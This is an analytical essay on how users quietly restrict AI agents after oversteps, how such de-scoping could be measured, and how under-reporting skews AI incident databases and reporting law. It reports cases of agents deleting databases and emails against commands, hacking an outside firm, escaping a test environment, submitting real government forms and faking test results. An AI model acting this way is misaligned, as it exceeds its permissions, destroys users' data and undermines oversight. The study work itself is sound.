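The most informative support ticket may go to a company other than the agent's vendor. When Claude Code destroyed Alexey Grigorev's database, Amazon's cloud support staff helped him recover the data because Amazon hosted it. A vendor that searched only its own tickets could miss many serious cases like this, and the host has little reason to record which agent ran the command.

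Public issue trackers, where users of a coding tool post problems for its developers, are more open to outside researchers. Yan's 30 episodes came from such reports. People who post there usually want the developers to fix something, so they describe the failure at length. Some also mention a workaround, such as switching a tool off, which lets a researcher see the failure and the restriction together. Because these users have reported the failure, their posts can show what de-scoping looks like but not how often it goes unreported.

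### Two ways to code one ticket

A customer whose agent has access to her email might write to support: "Please disconnect Gmail from my account, I can't find the setting. Also, can I see what went out on Tuesday?" A support team that sorts tickets by request would probably record this as a request to disconnect Gmail, while a researcher looking for failures might record the question about Tuesday as a possible sign that the agent sent something it shouldn't have.

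| Field | Sorted by request | Sorted by possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Account settings | Removed tool |
| Agent's behaviour | No entry | Possible unauthorised email on Tuesday |
| Reported by the customer? | No entry | No |
| Status | Solved once Gmail is disconnected | Open until someone checks Tuesday's session |

The support team's version is accurate but useless for studying agents. The researcher's version is more useful, but it could easily be wrong, because the customer may suspect that a colleague used her account or may want a copy of a message she wrote herself. The word "possible" therefore has to stay in the record until someone with permission to view the session log has compared it with the ticket. Two people should also code a sample of tickets separately, since a coder who expects to find oversteps is likely to see them in ordinary questions about past activity.

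If she had asked only for the disconnection, the researcher would have had no particular session to check, and her ticket would have looked the same as one from a customer who had switched email providers.

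## How could de-scoping be measured and tied to misalignment?

A vendor could measure de-scoping by comparing how often users restrict an agent soon after it oversteps with how often similar users restrict one after an ordinary session. The difference would show how strongly users react to oversteps, even if most individual restrictions have other causes. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for AI agents, but researchers running drug trials and smartphone studies have also had to work out why people stop using something.

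### Defining a downgrade

It isn't always obvious whether a change to an agent's settings counts as a downgrade. One solution is to sort each kind of action into one of four levels: blocked, allowed if the user approves, allowed if an automated check approves, and allowed without any check. A change counts as a downgrade if it moves at least one kind of action to a stricter level and none to a looser one.

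By this rule, someone who leaves Claude Code's auto mode for manual approval has usually made a downgrade. The exception is a user whose broad allow rules come back into force when she switches, letting some commands run unchecked. Analysts should put these mixed changes in a separate category, since she may still have been reacting to an overstep. A lower level doesn't necessarily mean the user is safer, because the levels only describe how much she has handed over.

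Several changes made close together should count as one downgrade. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, tracked permission changes on Android phones and found that people often revoked several permissions within a short time. A user who disconnects her email, calendar and file storage within five minutes has probably made one decision. Counting it as three would give extra weight to people with many connected tools, so the simplest rule is to record only whether each user made any downgrade.

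The restriction should also count only if it is still in place when the user next starts a session. This rule excludes the half-second mode changes that occur when someone cycles through the options, but it also excludes a user who gets nervous and restricts an agent for one afternoon. Recording how long each restriction lasted would help tell these cases apart.

### Time window and exclusions

The window should start at the suspected overstep, because some users react before the session ends. Seven days is a reasonable length. A one-hour window would miss a developer who finds the damage the next morning, and a three-month window would include many unrelated changes. Analysts need to choose the length before they see the results. Otherwise they could try ten windows and publish the one with the largest difference.

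The measure should count only changes made by the user, not those made by an administrator or the product itself, so the log must record who made each change. Half of the 132 participants in the study by Prange and colleagues had versions of Android that can remove permissions automatically, and the researchers could only work out afterwards which revocations might have been automatic. A vendor that changes the default mode should also pause the count for a few weeks, because many users will just be restoring their old settings.

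### Choosing the comparison group

The vendor has to identify suspected oversteps without looking at how the user responded, so a reviewer should compare the user's request with the agent's actions and see nothing that happened afterwards. If a session counted only when the user complained, people who restricted the agent without complaining would end up in the ordinary group. The episodes collected by Tang and colleagues would therefore be a poor starting point, because they all contain an objection.

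The two groups should be similar in ways that affect downgrades, such as the user's experience, the type of task, the starting mode and the product version. Their agents should also have taken a similar number of actions without approval, because an agent that takes 300 has more chances to overstep than one that takes three. The comparison should include only users who can downgrade. A user who already approves every action can't leave auto-approve, so including her would misleadingly lower the downgrade rate.

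Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. People who give an agent vague instructions may see more oversteps and also change their settings more often. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two groups in the week before the suspected overstep. If the overstep group was already making more downgrades then, the overstep can't be the whole explanation.

### The excess downgrade rate

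Let D mean that a user makes a downgrade within the window, and O that the user noticed an overstep. The excess downgrade rate is

E = P(D | O) − P(D | no O).

Here is an example in which all the numbers are illustrative:

| Group | Users | Users who downgrade | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed an overstep | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Did not | 98,000 | 2,940 | 3% |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,340 | 3.3% |

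The excess rate is 20% − 3% = 17 percentage points. But only 400 of the 3,340 downgrades, or 12%, follow an overstep. About 60 of those 400 are coincidental, since 3% of the 2,000 users would have restricted the agent anyway.

A single downgrade is weak evidence of an overstep, because far more users saw no overstep than saw one. Users who downgraded were still about seven times as likely to have noticed an overstep as users who didn't downgrade (12% against 1.7%).

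The difference between the groups, or excess rate, is much more informative because it doesn't depend on how common oversteps are. If only 200 users had noticed one, 1.3% of downgrades would follow an overstep, but the excess rate would still be 17 points. A longer window also lowers the share of downgrades that follow an overstep much more than it lowers the excess rate. If ordinary downgrades continue at 3% a week and all reactions to an overstep come in the first week, extending the window to four weeks would cut that share from 12% to about 5%, but the excess rate would only fall to about 15.5 points.

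The vendor could detect a difference this large with far fewer than 100,000 users. With 200 verified oversteps and 200 similar ordinary sessions, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points either way.

The hypothesis concerns users who filed no report, so the vendor must also exclude those who did. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 users reported the overstep and 60 of them also restricted the agent. That leaves 1,900 silent users, of whom 340 restricted it, a rate of 17.9% and an excess of about 15 points. If silent users are more likely to restrict an agent after an overstep, then those who restrict it must also be more likely to have seen one. The vendor can only exclude users whose reports it knows about, though, and some of the 1,900 may have told an employer or posted on a forum.

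### Discontinuation in drug trials

Psychiatrists have measured how well a treatment works by whether patients stop taking it. *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia* (Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues, 2005) reports the CATIE trial, which randomly assigned 1,493 patients at 57 American sites to one of five drugs for up to 18 months. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. The main outcome was whether and when patients stopped taking their drug for any reason, which the researchers chose because it combines patients' and doctors' judgements of a drug's benefits and drawbacks.

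Of the 1,432 patients in the analysis who took at least one dose, 1,061 (74%) stopped early. The table gives the share of each group that stopped and the three main recorded reasons.

| Drug | Stopped for any reason | Drug didn't work well enough | Side effects | Patient's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 64% | 15% | 19% | 24% |
| Risperidone | 74% | 27% | 10% | 30% |
| Perphenazine | 75% | 25% | 16% | 30% |
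| Ziprasidone | 79% | 24% | 15% | 34% |
| Quetiapine | 82% | 28% | 15% | 33% |

Patients on olanzapine were the least likely to stop taking their drug overall, but the most likely to stop because of side effects, especially weight gain. Someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that olanzapine was the easiest drug to tolerate. A total downgrade rate could mislead a vendor in the same way. An agent that does excellent work but sometimes ignores its limits might lose fewer permissions overall than a clumsy agent that never oversteps.

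Random assignment let Lieberman and colleagues attribute differences between the groups to the drugs, though a few comparisons need more care because ziprasidone was added to the trial late and patients with one movement disorder could not receive perphenazine. A vendor can't ethically make an agent overstep at random, but it could give a new model to a random half of its users first. If the new model overstepped less and its users made fewer downgrades, differences between the two groups of users would be unlikely to explain the result. The new model might also be more capable, so the experiment wouldn't show whether misalignment or lack of ability had caused the old model's extra overstepping.

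Without random assignment, the vendor has to know which users are likely to withdraw anyway, and that can vary between populations. In CATIE, patients tended to stop sooner if they were younger, had more severe symptoms or had used antipsychotics for longer. A later trial, *Randomized open-label study of second-generation antipsychotics for the treatment of schizophrenia*, found no link between withdrawal and overall symptom severity, and more withdrawal among patients who had been ill for a shorter time. Characteristics that work for matching software engineers may therefore not work for matching accountants.

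#### Finding the reason behind "patient's decision"

The most common recorded reason for stopping in CATIE was the patient's decision, which accounted for 428 of the 1,061 withdrawals. This category doesn't show why those patients decided to stop, much as a log entry showing that a user changed a setting doesn't show why the user changed it.

*Construct validity of 2 measures to assess reasons for antipsychotic discontinuation* (Faries, Ascher-Svanum and colleagues, 2012) tested more detailed questions in a 12-week trial. Among patients whose standard form gave "patient decision" as the reason for stopping, clinicians answering the new questionnaire attributed 42% of cases to a drug that didn't work well enough, 32% to side effects and 26% to something else. If CATIE's patients had the same mix of reasons, which is only a guess because the trials differed, side effects would explain about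 350 withdrawals instead of 213.

The researchers then checked the stated reasons against separate measurements of symptoms. When clinicians said that hallucinations, delusions and similar symptoms had not improved enough, patients' scores for those symptoms had fallen by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 6.8 points when clinicians said this was not a reason. The stated reasons were therefore somewhat related to how patients' symptoms had changed. A vendor could similarly test its own questions by checking users' stated reasons against session transcripts.

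Missing answers were more of a problem. Faries and colleagues obtained reasons from 160 of the 236 patients who stopped (68%), compared with 321 of the 360 who completed the trial (89%). Patients who gave reasons and those who didn't had similar characteristics at the start, but they may still have stopped for different reasons. Users who abandon an agent in anger may be the least willing to answer its vendor's questions.

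### Revoked permissions on smartphones

Revoking a phone app's permission is closer to a downgrade than stopping a drug, because the person can keep using the product. Prange and colleagues put a study app on the phones of 132 people, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks in 2022. It checked every two hours for changed permissions and asked about the reasons. The app recorded 1,802 revocations and collected reasons for 682 of them. People could choose more than one reason:

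| Reason | Share of the 682 revocations |
|---|---|
| Didn't need the feature | 52% |
| Concerned about privacy | 31% |
| Didn't think about it | 20% |
| Concerned about the device's security | 13% |

None of these answers refers to anything the app had done. Someone who revoked microphone access because an app had switched the microphone on unexpectedly would probably have chosen "privacy", as would someone who had never seen the app misbehave. The study therefore shows that people often withdraw permissions for mundane reasons, but it doesn't show how often they do so because of misconduct.

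It also shows why the timing of the question matters. Halfway through the study, 92 participants said they had previously revoked a permission. Of these, 59 (64%) cited privacy and only one said they hadn't thought about it. When the app asked soon after a revocation, people cited privacy half as often and said they hadn't thought about it in a fifth of cases. The first figures count people and the second count revocations, so they aren't strictly comparable, but people may well give better reasons in hindsight than they had at the time.

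Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, asked similar questions when people removed an app. Their 157 participants removed apps 1,944 times in six weeks, and the researchers asked about 775 of these removals. The most common reason was no longer using the app (39.6%). Only 4.1% of removals involved permissions that the user wasn't comfortable granting, but those 32 removals came from 15% of the participants, so a cause that explains few removals can still affect a fair number of people. One participant accused an app of misusing the location access it had been given and wrote, "Uninstalling for this abuse of GPS." This is about as close as these studies come to showing a user restrict an app because it overstepped.

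There is some evidence that people respond to what software does and don't just follow fixed habits. *A Large Scale Study of Users Behaviors, Expectations and Engagement* (Prange and colleagues), which covered 1,719 people, found that users were more likely to deny a permission request they hadn't expected. But denying a new request is easier than withdrawing a permission that an app already relies on.

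Wu and colleagues ran a comparable test with an imaginary AI agent. Participants answered 20 questions about sharing data, and in five of these the agent also asked for data it didn't need. The proportion of participants who never chose "always share" was 17.2% when all the requested data was necessary and 25.6% when some wasn't. This difference could be because participants had only five chances to choose it in the second case, compared with 15 in the first. The results for "never share" are more convincing, because the proportion who never chose it fell from 32% to 21.2% even though they had fewer chances to choose it. However, the participants were refusing data in a made-up scenario, so this is only indirect evidence about real downgrades.

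### Misalignment or lack of ability

The excess downgrade rate shows that users react to something in the flagged sessions, but they might react just as strongly to bad work. A third group of sessions, in which the agent stayed within its limits but did the task badly, would help to test this. If, for example, 20% of users made a downgrade after an overstep, 15% after bad work and 3% after an ordinary session, only 5 points of the 17-point excess would be specific to oversteps, and downgrades would mostly measure dissatisfaction.

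It also helps to know whether the agent was otherwise doing well. In *Discontinuation of treatment of schizophrenic patients is driven by poor symptom response*, an analysis of four trials, patients who quit because of poor response had improved less than those who completed treatment. Those who quit because of side effects had been improving about as much as the completers. Similarly, lack of ability is an unlikely reason for a user to take away an agent's permission if the agent's code passes its tests and the user keeps the code.

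Reviewers will still disagree about causes. When two researchers working with Tang and colleagues labelled the causes of 100 episodes, they agreed on 65%, and a language model matched their final labels in 72%. One reason causes are hard to judge is that users leave things out of their requests. In 44.1% of the episodes where an agent misread a developer's intent, the request had an important gap. For example, an agent told to add pagination built a page that scrolls endlessly when the developer wanted separate numbered pages. The agent didn't do what the developer intended, but it's hard to call that a sign of bad character in the model. Reviewers should be able to label a cause "unclear", and the vendor should publish the excess rate with and without the unclear cases.

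### Unnoticed oversteps

A vendor that finds oversteps in transcripts will include many that the users never noticed. It will also flag some sessions by mistake. If unnoticed oversteps and false alarms are followed by downgrades at the ordinary rate, then

measured excess = *v* × *n* × E,

where *v* is the share of flagged sessions that contain a real overstep and *n* is the share of real oversteps that users noticed. With the earlier E of 17 points, *v* = 0.9 and *n* = 0.5, the measured excess would be only about 7.7 points. A small excess could therefore mean that users hardly react, or that they react strongly to the few oversteps they see.

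To tell these apart, the vendor needs an estimate of *n*. Smartphone researchers have had a similar problem, because apps often use data without the owner knowing. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) recorded when apps on 36 people's phones used protected data, then interviewed the owners. At least 80% would have preferred to prevent at least one request, and overall the owners considered more than a third of the requests invasive. A vendor could show consenting users a list of an agent's recent actions and ask which ones they already knew about. It should ask this *before* asking whether they object, since people may be reluctant to admit that they missed something they now find alarming.

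Oversteps that users don't notice wouldn't show up in the downgrade data, even with a good estimate of *n*. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, more participants said they had experienced the failure categories that were rated as easier to notice (ρ = 0.46). Those failures may be more common, but people may also have experienced the less noticeable ones without knowing it.

### Users who leave or use several agents

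A user who abandons an agent may never change its settings, so a measure based only on downgrades would count her as someone who didn't react. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), 2% of the users surveyed said they had deleted an app instead of removing its permissions. That small share of phone users isn't a reliable guide to how many people give up on an agent that has deleted their files.

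CATIE avoided this problem by counting every kind of withdrawal. A vendor could do the same by publishing a second figure that includes anyone who stops using the agent for, say, 30 days. If another 5% of users left after an overstep and another 1% after an ordinary session, the combined rates would be 25% and 4%, and the excess would rise from 17 to 21 percentage points. The two figures should stay separate because people also stop using a product when they change jobs or finish a project.

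Many people use more than one agent. Someone whose coding agent oversteps might keep its settings but give the risky work to a competitor's agent. Her vendor would see only a drop in certain requests, so the excess rate would be too low. She might also restrict every agent she uses because one of them deleted a folder. The other vendors would then record downgrades their agents didn't cause. This shouldn't create a false excess if it happens equally often in both groups, but it makes individual downgrades even harder to interpret.

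No single vendor can solve this problem with its own logs. Prange and colleagues used a study app that could check permissions for all the apps installed on a phone. Researchers could recruit volunteers and check permissions for all the agents on their computers in the same way.

### A prompt and a transcript review

When a user makes a downgrade, the product could ask one optional question: "What was the main reason for this change?" The answers might be:

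- The agent did something I hadn't asked for
- It did what I asked, but badly
- It stopped or asked for permission too often
- Cost, privacy or company rules
- I don't need this any more
- No particular reason
- Something else

Bonné and colleagues offer a useful model for the details. Before their main study, they asked about 1,000 people an open question about each type of decision and built the answer lists from the replies. They randomized the order of the answers, except for "Other". They asked at most five questions a day, and at most one a day about removed apps. They didn't mention privacy until the final survey, so that participants wouldn't start looking for privacy problems. A vendor should likewise avoid introducing its question with a warning about agents that overstep.

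Mittal and colleagues also suggest adding simple tools that let users flag unexpected behaviour as it happens. Anyone who chooses the first answer has now reported the problem to the vendor, but they should still count as silent in the measure if they hadn't told anyone before the question appeared. The vendor would therefore also need to ask some users whether they had already told someone.

Stated reasons need checking because users can be wrong about what an agent did or choose the first plausible answer. The vendor could ask users for permission to review the transcript of the session before the change, and should also ask a sample of users who didn't downgrade, for comparison. Two reviewers would then judge each session independently, without knowing whether the user changed anything. If the stated reasons are reliable, reviewers should find oversteps far more often among users who chose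 "did something I hadn't asked for" than among those who chose "cost".

A language model could do the first review, but people would have to check its work. Tang and colleagues inspected 100 of their model's early findings and found that it sometimes blamed the agent without having seen a relevant file or command. That would be a serious problem for this measure, because the agent may have had permission that the reviewer can't see.

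People who share transcripts may be unusual. The vendor can test for this by comparing their settings data with that of users who refuse. Bonné and colleagues made a similar check and found that people granted 86% of the permission requests they were surveyed about, close to the 84% for all requests. If consenting users downgrade at twice the usual rate, the vendor shouldn't apply the results to everyone else.

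### Results that would count against the hypothesis

The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be that downgrades were no more common after oversteps that reviewers had verified and users had noticed than after ordinary sessions. Suppose 7 of 200 users made a downgrade after such an overstep, compared with 6 of 200 similar users after an ordinary session. The difference would be 0.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. That would rule out an effect near the 17 points in the example, but not a very small one. A null result would be much weaker evidence if a model had flagged the sessions but nobody had checked them, because false alarms and unnoticed oversteps could have hidden a real reaction.

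Several other results would also weaken the case:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The overstep group already made more downgrades in the week before | The groups contain different kinds of user |
| Downgrades are as common after bad work as after oversteps | Users are reacting to poor results in general |
| The excess disappears once the vendor removes users who filed a report | People who restrict an agent usually report it too |
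| As many users loosen their settings after an overstep as tighten them | Oversteps prompt users to adjust settings in both directions |
| Transcripts don't support the reasons users give | The prompt isn't measuring the real cause |

A positive result could still be of little practical use. To calculate the excess rate, the vendor must already be able to find oversteps in transcripts, and if it can find them all, it doesn't need downgrades to find them. The harder test is whether the vendor can use downgrades to find oversteps that its other checks missed.

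From sessions that the automated checks had passed as normal, reviewers could read 1,000 that came shortly before a downgrade and 1,000 similar ones that didn't. If they found an overstep in 40 of the sessions before a downgrade and in 10 of the others (invented figures), downgrades would help the vendor find oversteps that the checks had missed. If they found about 10 in each group, the vendor would do just as well by choosing sessions to review at random.

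## How do unreported failures distort incident databases?

Unreported failures make AI agents look safer than they are and distort which kinds of failure look common. A case usually enters an incident database only after someone has noticed it and made it public, so these databases hold many spectacular data deletions and few oversteps that a user quietly reversed. When users restrict an agent, they also prevent some later incidents, and the lower count can look like an improvement in the agent.

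### Where the cases come from

Anyone can submit a case through a link on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page, and the editors also look for cases themselves. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. At least 13 of the titles name Kosovo, while only 11 incidents are grouped under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton, who edits the roundup, had searched Kosovo's local press and then its older coverage because of reports of manipulated media around an election there. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur.

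Few of those 11 incidents are oversteps. At least six involve attackers or fraudsters, such as a group that allegedly used Google's Gemini to build phishing sites. The clearest overstep is a case from February 2026, in which an agent built on OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete Summer Yue's emails despite commands to stop. Yue is an AI alignment director at Meta, which presumably helped the story reach the press. A less prominent user might have disconnected the inbox without reporting the failure.

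The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that works from news articles, so it can't classify an overstep that no journalist wrote about. For each event, it publishes an AI-generated summary and a reason for labelling the event an incident or a hazard. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that wiped the records of a company supplying software to car rental businesses. This was labelled an incident because it had harmed the company and its customers. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) has the same label because the article reports actual harm and doesn't merely warn of it.

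*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data security company Cyera, started with 7,246 records from September 2023 to May 2026. They came from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and practitioners' reports. Cyera used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 verified cases of damage relevant to companies, 188 of them without an outside attacker.

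The figure of 188 needs some care. Cyera's published categories add up to 218, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one category or the categories include some attacks. Cyera also uses the term "agent" broadly, with one category including robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers. The company sells a product for controlling agents, so a large count helps its marketing. It is still fairly open about the collection's gaps, and Halamish and Tokarev write that "the categories that leave no trace are almost certainly undercounted".

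Cyera also describes something close to silent de-scoping. It says that when an agent gets around a guardrail or gives itself extra privileges without visible damage, a company may "quietly revert the change or overlook it entirely". This impression comes from talking to customers, and Cyera gives no figure for how often it happens.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller list of cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases:

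| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, which describe its new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR says it updates the page when it finds new cases, but the total hasn't changed much. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still put the total at 44 after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In that incident, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, hundreds of agents coordinated to hack an outside company to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test.

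Anthropic accounts for 21 of the cases and OpenAI for three, probably because Anthropic publishes more of them. Thirteen of Anthropic's cases involve a single model, Mythos Preview. METR selected its own 18 cases from more than 100 solutions that its staff judged to be cheating, keeping the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. None of the four sources is a complaint from an ordinary customer, so a user's case could reach the list only if a company chose to disclose it.

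METR found that no agent in the 44 cases on its list had taken effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to get onto the list, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

Newer collections mostly reorganise the same public material. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database, so it has the same gaps. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers only agents and supports each record with a sentence quoted from a source, but it too is limited to disclosed events.

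### What a count contains

The five steps from failure to report can be reduced to two here, noticing and reporting. The number of entries for one kind of failure is then

entries = occurrences × P(notice) × P(report | notice),

where "report" covers everything between noticing the failure and getting it into the database, including the editor's decision to add it. The table applies the model to two kinds of failure, with invented numbers.

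| Kind of failure | Occurrences | Noticed | Reported once noticed | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, such as a deleted database | 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 45 |
| Hidden, such as a faked test result | 200 | 20% | 10% | 4 |

In this example, visible failures are five times as common as hidden ones, but the database contains about 11 times as many reports of them. People who discover a hidden failure are twice as likely to report it as people who notice a visible one, perhaps because it alarms them more, but this only partly makes up for how few people discover hidden failures.

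The distortion can also go the other way. If people reported half of the hidden failures they noticed, the database would have 20 entries for them, and visible failures would look only about twice as common. Correcting a count requires knowing both probabilities for each kind of failure, and nobody has measured them for agents. The 5% in the table is plausible, since the median study of drug reactions found about 6% were reported. Reddit complaints are no substitute, since Mittal and colleagues found that they hardly track experience.

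Silent de-scoping lowers the chance that a failure is reported. The effect is probably largest for small oversteps that users can quickly undo, because these seldom cause the lasting damage that would attract a journalist.

Even a developer with full access to the logs can be slow to notice a failure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A database compiled in August would not have included it, and a user who never looked at the agent's outgoing messages might never have found it.

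The pattern in the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues selected from the two main repositories fits the model. In 261, the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Only 38 involved a user who couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or planned to do. Visibility problems may actually be rarer, but a user who can't see what an agent is doing would also find it harder to report them. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the relative sizes of their categories.

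Researchers can also miss cases that are already in a database. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 that should have been included. At that rate, the search missed about 228 qualifying incidents, roughly a quarter of those in the repositories.

A rising count is just as hard to interpret. According to the security firm RockCyber, which cites the annual AI Index, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Cyera found only 27 cases of agent damage between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which would increase the number of failures even if the agents behaved no worse. More press interest could have raised the count as well. If 10,000 failures happened every year and the chance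 of one reaching a database went from 2% to 3%, the number of entries would rise from 200 to 300. (These figures are invented.)

The public record appears to be a small fraction of what the labs know. Mills reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026, many of them not yet public. Dividing METR's count of 44 by that number would not give a reporting rate, because the two cover different things. The investigations include unsuccessful attempts and tests in which staff tried to make the models misbehave, and METR excludes such tests. Most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm, so they would probably not qualify for a database built around harm.

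### Fewer incidents because agents do less

Under-reporting hides incidents that happened. Restriction stops some incidents from happening, which is good for the user but makes a trend harder to read.

Suppose agents cause 100 incidents over 1,000 units of exposure, where a unit might be 100 hours of work without human approval. Users then tighten their permissions, and the next quarter brings 50 incidents over 400 units. (All of these numbers are illustrative.) The incident rates are

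100 / 1,000 = 0.100 and 50 / 400 = 0.125.

The count has halved but the rate has risen by 25%, so someone who looked only at the count would conclude that agents had become safer, when each hour of unsupervised work had become riskier. The two distortions can also combine. If the chance of a report also fell from 5% to 4% because more users were handling problems privately, the database would go from five entries to two.

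Laboratory tests avoid this problem because the developer knows how many runs it carried out. Mills notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, which Anthropic had designed so that the model couldn't complete the task any other way. Anthropic could compare that rate with another model's in the same experiment. Public databases don't contain such rates because an entry about a deleted folder, for example, doesn't include the number of folders that agents handled correctly that week.

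Total exposure has probably been growing, because more people use agents and give them more freedom. People who read public incident counts therefore usually mistake growth in use for a decline in safety. Within a single company, or for a single feature, they are more likely to mistake a drop in use for an improvement in safety after a bad incident has made everyone cautious.

Choosing the unit of exposure is also difficult, since users are likely to withdraw the permissions that worry them most. Imagine that a company's agents work 1,000 hours a month, 200 of them with permission to delete files, and make 20 bad deletions. The company then withdraws the permission from most of them. Its agents now work 900 hours a month, 50 of them with the permission, and make five bad deletions. Measured against all hours, the rate has fallen from 2 to about 0.6 per 100 hours. Measured against the hours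 in which a deletion was possible, it is still 10 per 100, and the agents are as error-prone as before. An exposure figure should therefore count only activity in which the failure could have occurred.

### Estimating missing cases from two lists

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't caught. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

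Two incident lists can stand in for the two catches. Suppose one list has 80 cases, another has 60, and 12 cases are on both. The first list contains 12 of the second list's 60 cases, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all cases, there must be 80 / 0.20 = 400 of them. In general,

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the lists and m is the number of cases they share. The lists contain 128 different cases between them, so 272 would be missing from both.

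The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other, which is false for incident databases. The PocketOS deletion is in the OECD's monitor and Cyera's collection, and Wang and colleagues also cite it. Cyera drew on the other databases directly, which guarantees some overlap. Because famous cases appear on several lists, the lists look more complete than they are and the estimate is too low.

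The error can be large. Suppose 10 of the 12 shared cases were so famous that both lists were certain to include them. Without those cases, the lists have 70 and 50 entries and share only two, so the estimate for ordinary cases is 70 × 50 / 2 = 1,750. Adding the famous cases back gives a total of 1,760, more than four times the first estimate. An overlap of two is also too small to rely on, since one more shared case would cut the estimate for ordinary cases to about 1,170.

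The formula is also unreliable on real lists. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in the AIAAIC repository and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with six in both. The formula gives about 53 such incidents. Their wider search returned 979 records, of which 29 were duplicates across the two repositories, and the same formula then gives more than 7,000. The two estimates needn't agree, because the wider search included chatbots and many records that the researchers later excluded. But the overlap also fell, from six of the 16 incidents with "agent" in the title in the AI Incident Database to about one in eleven in the wider search. Those incidents may be better known, which would push the estimate down, or the researchers may have missed matches between records that described the same event differently, which would push it up. There is no easy way to tell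 how far these errors cancel out.

With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some of the dependence between them, but adding lists doesn't help count cases that could never appear on any list. If another 600 users each undid an overstep, changed a setting and told nobody, the lists would still have 80 and 60 entries with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 400. Silent de-scoping consists mostly of such cases, so capture–recapture can at best estimate how many incidents that had some chance of being reported are missing from the databases.

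### Does anyone have to report a contained overstep?

Legal duties could fill some of the gap, but the main laws set their thresholds well above the typical contained case.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. From August 2025, the Act required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The same definition applies to the Act's separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

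California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 and in force from January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

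The newest US guidance comes much closer to covering an ordinary overstep. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* was published in October 2026 by the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and these actions compromise explicit or implicit limits on the task or on human oversight. Hoefer explains that an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

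The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The next table applies the three definitions to three cases, and its answers are unofficial interpretations.

| Case | EU AI Act | SB 53 | US key practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent edits a second project and the user restores it | No | No | Probably not, unless the edits count as "significant" |
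| An agent deletes a company's live database and backups | Perhaps, if this is serious harm to property | No, without injuries or catastrophic damage | Probably, if the agent broke a limit on its task |
| A model under test submits real government forms | Probably not, if no harm follows | Probably not | Yes, on Hoefer's reading |

The third case is real. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the live version on a US State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and it became public in October.

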